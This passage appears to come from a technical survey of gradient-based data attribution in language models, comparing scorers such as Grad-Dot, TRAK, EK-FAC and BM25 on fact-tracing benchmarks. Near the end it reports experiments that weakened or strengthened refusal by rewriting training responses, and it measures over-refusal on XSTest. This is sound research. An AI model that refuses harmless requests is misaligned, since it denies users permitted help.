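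As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, recall fell for the scorers that had started well, from 0.88 to 0.07 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Repetition may not explain the whole drop, because the models also saw each document fewer times. Each model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw a document 200 times when there was one per function and only four times when there were 50.

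### Why confidently predicted tokens vanish

Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is $-\log p$. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. By the chain rule, the gradients of the two losses are

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla L_{\text{LO}} = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p,$$

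and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{LO}}.$$

The gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy multiplies the length by $1-p$. A token with $p = 0.5$ keeps half of its log-odds gradient, while a token with $p = 0.99$ keeps 1%. For a document of $T$ tokens, with $u_t$ as the log-odds gradient of token $t$, standard Grad-Dot is

$$g_q^\top g_z = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)\,g_q^\top u_t.$$

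Suppose one token states the answer and has a log-odds product $g_q^\top u_t$ of 10, while an incidental word has a product of 1. If the model predicts the answer with probability 0.99 and the incidental word with probability 0.5, the answer contributes 0.1 to the sum and the incidental word contributes 0.5, five times as much.

When the answer is a single token, switching the query's loss doesn't change the ranking of training documents, because it multiplies every document's score by the same number. The switch affects the ranking only when it is applied to the training documents' loss.

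Discounting these tokens, as cross-entropy does, is appropriate for estimating the effect of one more training step, which is what Grad-Dot estimates. Another step on a token the model already predicts with 99% confidence would do little. But finding the source of a fact means finding the documents that taught it to the model while $p$ was still low. The log-odds gradient remedies the low-loss penalty described earlier by undoing the shrinking token by token, though it can't undo changes in the gradient's direction since the model learned the fact. Using earlier checkpoints is another possible remedy, but on the functions without distractors, TracIn reached a recall of only 0.21 with eight checkpoints and the usual loss.

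### Choosing and combining tokens

Yu and colleagues also tried averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. For one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with the top ten tokens, 0.35 with the log-odds loss and 1.00 with both changes.

How much each step helps depends on the setting. Without distractors, the new loss alone raised recall from 0.11 to 1.00. With distractors, it gave an average recall of only 0.05 over the different numbers of documents, mainly because of document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a genuine document about 250, so averaging the log-odds scores divides the genuine document's total by a number about 20 times as large. Summing the scores instead raised recall to 0.85, and the top-ten rule raised it to 0.99.

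The table shows how the two changes together affect the comparison with EK-FAC. The figures are averages over the different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task | Grad-Dot, standard | EK-FAC, standard | Grad-Dot, both changes | EK-FAC, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

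EK-FAC's large lead on the functions disappears, so most of that lead came from a weakness in the standard score that Grad-Dot can avoid without curvature. EK-FAC stays well ahead on the sorting rules, however. LoGra allows a closer comparison because Yu and colleagues ran it on the same projected gradients with and without its curvature matrix. With both changes and distractors, recall was 0.74 with the matrix and 0.93 without it.

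Switching from cross-entropy to the log-odds loss also changed which tokens scored highest. In one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds loss, the words naming the correct queue scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

TRAK as published has the same problem at the level of whole documents. It starts from log-odds gradients but multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, which measures the document's difficulty regardless of the query. This factor was between 0.17 and 0.20 for distractors and below 0.01 for the genuine documents, which the model had memorised. The difference outweighed all the information about the query in the score, so TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query.

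These models are an extreme case. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three models tested. A model that has memorised its documents this thoroughly predicts many of their tokens with near certainty, and the two losses differ most on those tokens. The number of tokens to keep is also a new setting, and it is hard to tune outside a benchmark because the true sources are unknown.

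### Retraining without the top-ranked text

CATT tests whether a scorer finds the documents that state a fact, but other documents can also affect the answer. A distractor trains the model to produce the correct value after the query's exact wording, so it may well influence the prediction, though only retraining the model can show whether it does. The benchmark counts it as an error either way.

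Yu and colleagues ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, a set of 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts it had learned from this data. For each scorer, they deleted the examples it ranked highest for these facts, retrained with eight seeds, and compared accuracy on the facts with that of models retrained on all the data. The largest deletion removed 11,522 examples, which is the number that state one of the 50 facts. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

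| Scorer | As published | Log-odds loss | Log-odds loss and top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | Not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |

The loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and choosing the top ten tokens adds little. Someone comparing the improved EK-FAC with standard Grad-Dot would see a gap of 39 points and might credit all of it to curvature, but the gap is 23 points when both methods use the same loss and choice of tokens. Any comparison of language-model scorers has to match these two choices to measure the value of curvature.

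Curvature still helped in this test. EK-FAC beat Grad-Dot at all three deletion sizes, with leads of 10, 6 and 22 points under the log-odds loss. The standard errors cover only variation between retraining seeds, and a different set of 50 facts could change the gaps.

Deleting every example that states one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, much less than deleting the examples EK-FAC ranked highest, which included 28% of those examples. Yu and colleagues point out that some top-ranked examples teach the typical answers for a whole relation, such as the country a place is in. Accuracy on other facts with the same relations also fell, by 14 points for the improved EK-FAC and 8 for the improved Grad-Dot, so roughly a third of each scorer's effect was not specific to the chosen facts. Deleting the examples that state the facts had a more specific effect, lowering accuracy on the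 related facts by only about 1 point.

Changing the loss may be less useful for pretraining data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports that ordinary loss gradients worked better than the alternatives it tested, including TRAK's margin, a form of the log-odds. Its models made only two passes over 160 billion tokens of web text, so they had probably memorised far less of their training data.

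### Answer format

The subject and format of training examples can vary independently, but in ordinary benchmarks they tend to go together. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, are often multiple choice. To separate subject from format, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and code. Two formats ask for a judgment, such as true or false. Four ask for the label of one of four options, such as a letter from A to D. The last asks for the answer in JSON, a structured data format.

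This gave 35 datasets, each with 64 examples. Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on each answer, leaving out the model's embedding tables so that shared vocabulary couldn't create similarity by itself. For each pair of datasets $A$ and $B$, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples to get $\bar c(A,B)$. Datasets with varied gradients have low averages even with themselves, so they corrected for this:

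$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\bar c(A,B)}{\sqrt{\bar c(A,A)\,\bar c(B,B)}}$$

If examples within each dataset have an average cosine of 0.1 and examples from different datasets have an average of 0.04, the corrected value is 0.4.

Datasets from different benchmarks with the same format had corrected cosines near 0.4. When the same benchmark appeared in two different classes of format, such as true/false and multiple choice, the value was near zero, about the same as for datasets that shared neither benchmark nor format class. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of post-training.

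The result applies to whole datasets. Averaging over all pairs keeps what a dataset's examples have in common and cancels most of what distinguishes one question from another. Each question has only one counterpart among the 64 in another format, so even a strong match between the two would barely change the average. Gradient cosines could still pick out the relevant question among examples that all have the same format.

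Kim and colleagues also looked for the effect in data selected by LESS, a 2024 method that chooses fine-tuning data by adding up gradient cosines over several checkpoints. LESS had picked the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, answers consisting of a single option letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for a reasoning benchmark, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a benchmark with short answers.

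These ratios can make the effect look bigger than it is. Multiple-choice answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, so they accounted for about 3% of the selection for MMLU. The ratio for worked reasoning also depends on how the examples are classified, and drops to 1.7 under a broader definition. Because format and subject are correlated in ordinary data like this pool, we can't tell from the selections alone whether LESS was matching format or subject.

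Kim and colleagues question the belief that gradient similarity reveals related skills, but they add that training on examples in the target's format often does improve benchmark scores. Format can also influence the behaviour being attributed. If training on examples with option-letter answers makes a model more likely to answer with a letter, a scorer that ranks those examples highly is correct about that part of the behaviour. The ranking may still be of little help to someone who wants to know where the model learned which letter to choose.

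Subtracting the average gradient of other queries in the same format, as in the earlier check for query dependence, should remove much of this shared component. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* does something similar through curvature. Examples that mimicked the wording of the query template kept appearing near the top of the rankings, so the researchers built the curvature matrix partly from the queries' own gradients. Its inverse then shrinks directions common to all the queries. This use of curvature has little to do with predicting how the loss changes after a deletion.

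*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, tests whether methods can find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. Adding safe responses to similar prompts, such as refusals, made the task harder. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, Grad-Dot's average precision fell from 0.550 to 0.302. Using curvature, as EK-FAC does, did not prevent a similar drop, from 0.609 to 0.334. The average precision of WildGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

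### Word overlap as a rival

BM25, a standard search formula, is a baseline for text that takes little compute and needs no model. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for length. In *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues (2022) compared BM25 with gradient cosines and with the similarity of a model's internal representations. For this comparison, they created the FTRACE benchmark, which matches fill-in-the-blank questions with the training sentences that state the same fact.

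Neither kind of method beat BM25, even after extensive tuning and with candidate lists designed to favour them. Akyürek and colleagues attributed this partly to vanishing gradients late in training, which fits the later analysis of confident tokens. They tested early scorers, so the result is weak evidence about current methods.

Later studies disagree about BM25 partly because some count how many of the sources a method finds, while others measure how much the examples it selects change the model.

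| Test | Better at finding the sources | Larger effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing*, Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | TrackStar, after one training step |
| Jiao and colleagues, FTRACE | BM25 | LESS, after removal |
| Jiao and colleagues, false facts | Gradient cosines | Gradient cosines, after removal |
| Yu and colleagues, FTRACE-TREX | BM25 | EK-FAC with log-odds loss, after removal |

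*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* introduces a method called TrackStar. It tests retrieved passages one at a time on an 8-billion-parameter model, with the kind of one-step test described earlier. Many of the influential passages reinforced the model's expectations about a type of relation, a common entity or a name without stating the fact being traced. As models grew and trained on more text, the influential passages stated the fact more often.

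In the FTRACE-TREX retraining test, BM25's choices included 76% of the examples that state the facts, but deleting BM25's choices lowered accuracy by only 15 points. This drop was larger than the one for standard Grad-Dot but smaller than the drop for any scorer that used the log-odds loss.

BM25 also does better when a query and its sources share rare words. On CATT it found all the sources for the functions and the sorting rules, and 96% with distractors, because each function's name is unique and the rules use distinctive words. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by changing the answers in some training examples, for instance from Italy to Canada. They then traced queries that the model had learned to answer falsely. A training example about where a cheese was created could help explain why the model wrongly said that a person died in Canada, even though the two texts share almost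 no distinctive words apart from the answer.

The next table gives the share of these sources that each method found in its top 50.

| Model | BM25 | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.466 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.236 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.626 |

Grad-Dot beat BM25 on the two smaller models but fell behind it on the largest, while Grad-Cos beat BM25 on all three. Grad-Dot probably fell behind because long gradients dominate the plain product. The removal test gave a similar result. Jiao and colleagues deleted the top ten examples that each method chose for each changed answer, then retrained the largest model. The model still gave the false answer to 32.5% of the queries with Grad-Dot's choices removed, 27.3% with BM25's and 1.0% with Grad-Cos's. Testing only Grad-Dot on that model would therefore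 lead someone to conclude that gradients are worse than a word search.

On the original FTRACE questions, the same study found that BM25 did far better than the gradient methods. For the largest model, BM25 placed 86.6% of the sources in its top 50, compared with 1.3% for Grad-Dot and 25.7% for Grad-Cos. The scorers were the same in both tests, so the reversal comes from the difference between the tests.

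The number of candidates also matters. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing*, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct source) was 0.401 with about 300 distracting sentences per query. It fell to 0.001 when TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences. A good result on a short candidate list therefore doesn't show that a scorer can search a whole training set.

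### Reweighting and rewriting the selected examples

Gradient-based selection doesn't always beat random selection when models are retrained. In the abstention experiments described earlier, Luo and colleagues retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters after deleting the influence-selected examples or doubling their weight. The effects were unstable, and neither change had a consistent advantage over doing the same to random examples. The effect also didn't increase steadily when they tried other weights.

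The effects were weak in their experiment on refusing unsafe requests. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, where a higher score means safer behaviour. Doubling the weight of examples that should have strengthened refusal lowered the score to 0.816. The score rose to 0.863 when they doubled the weight of examples that should have weakened refusal, and to 0.853 when they did the same with random examples. Both selected groups moved the score in the wrong direction, though the changes are small enough that training noise could explain them.

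Rewriting the responses had much larger effects. When Luo and colleagues replaced refusals with compliant answers, the HarmBench score fell to 0.416 for the examples with the most positive influence scores and 0.584 for those with the most negative, compared with 0.631 for random examples. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model originally abstained on 46.9% of unanswerable questions. Adding abstentions to random examples raised this to 50.2%, and adding them to the selected groups raised it to 59.7% and 63.3%.

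Influence scores predict the effect of giving more or less weight to the original response. If rewriting changes example $z$ into $z'$, the score changes by

$$s(q,z')-s(q,z)=g_q^\top R\,(g_{z'}-g_z).$$

Luo and colleagues computed this change while holding the checkpoint, the query's gradient and the curvature fixed. Examples that had scored as harmful to abstention had the largest score changes, and their scores switched sign when their responses became abstentions.

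Li and colleagues decompose a score into a kernel and two errors, which suggests why rewriting a response is more powerful than deleting it. A new response to the same prompt probably leaves much of the kernel intact but produces a large error, since the model gives it low probability. Deleting the original response removes only what the model learned from it, which may be little or may also be learned from the rest of the data.

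Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, whether or not the original response abstained. For aligned rewriting, choosing the examples with the largest absolute scores worked about as well as using the signed ranking. The scores were therefore better at finding prompts relevant to the behaviour than at predicting whether the original responses encouraged or discouraged it.

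However, relevance to the topic was not enough by itself. The probe of internal representations picked the examples that most strongly signalled an unanswerable question, but it did little better than random choice at strengthening abstention. Many of the original responses in those examples probably abstained already, so rewriting them could change little.

The larger effects came with some loss of precision. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 70.7% for one selected group and 67.7% for the other, compared with 72.7% for random examples. In the safety experiment, rewriting the examples with the most positive scores as refusals cut the result on XSTest, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples left it almost unchanged at 0.504.
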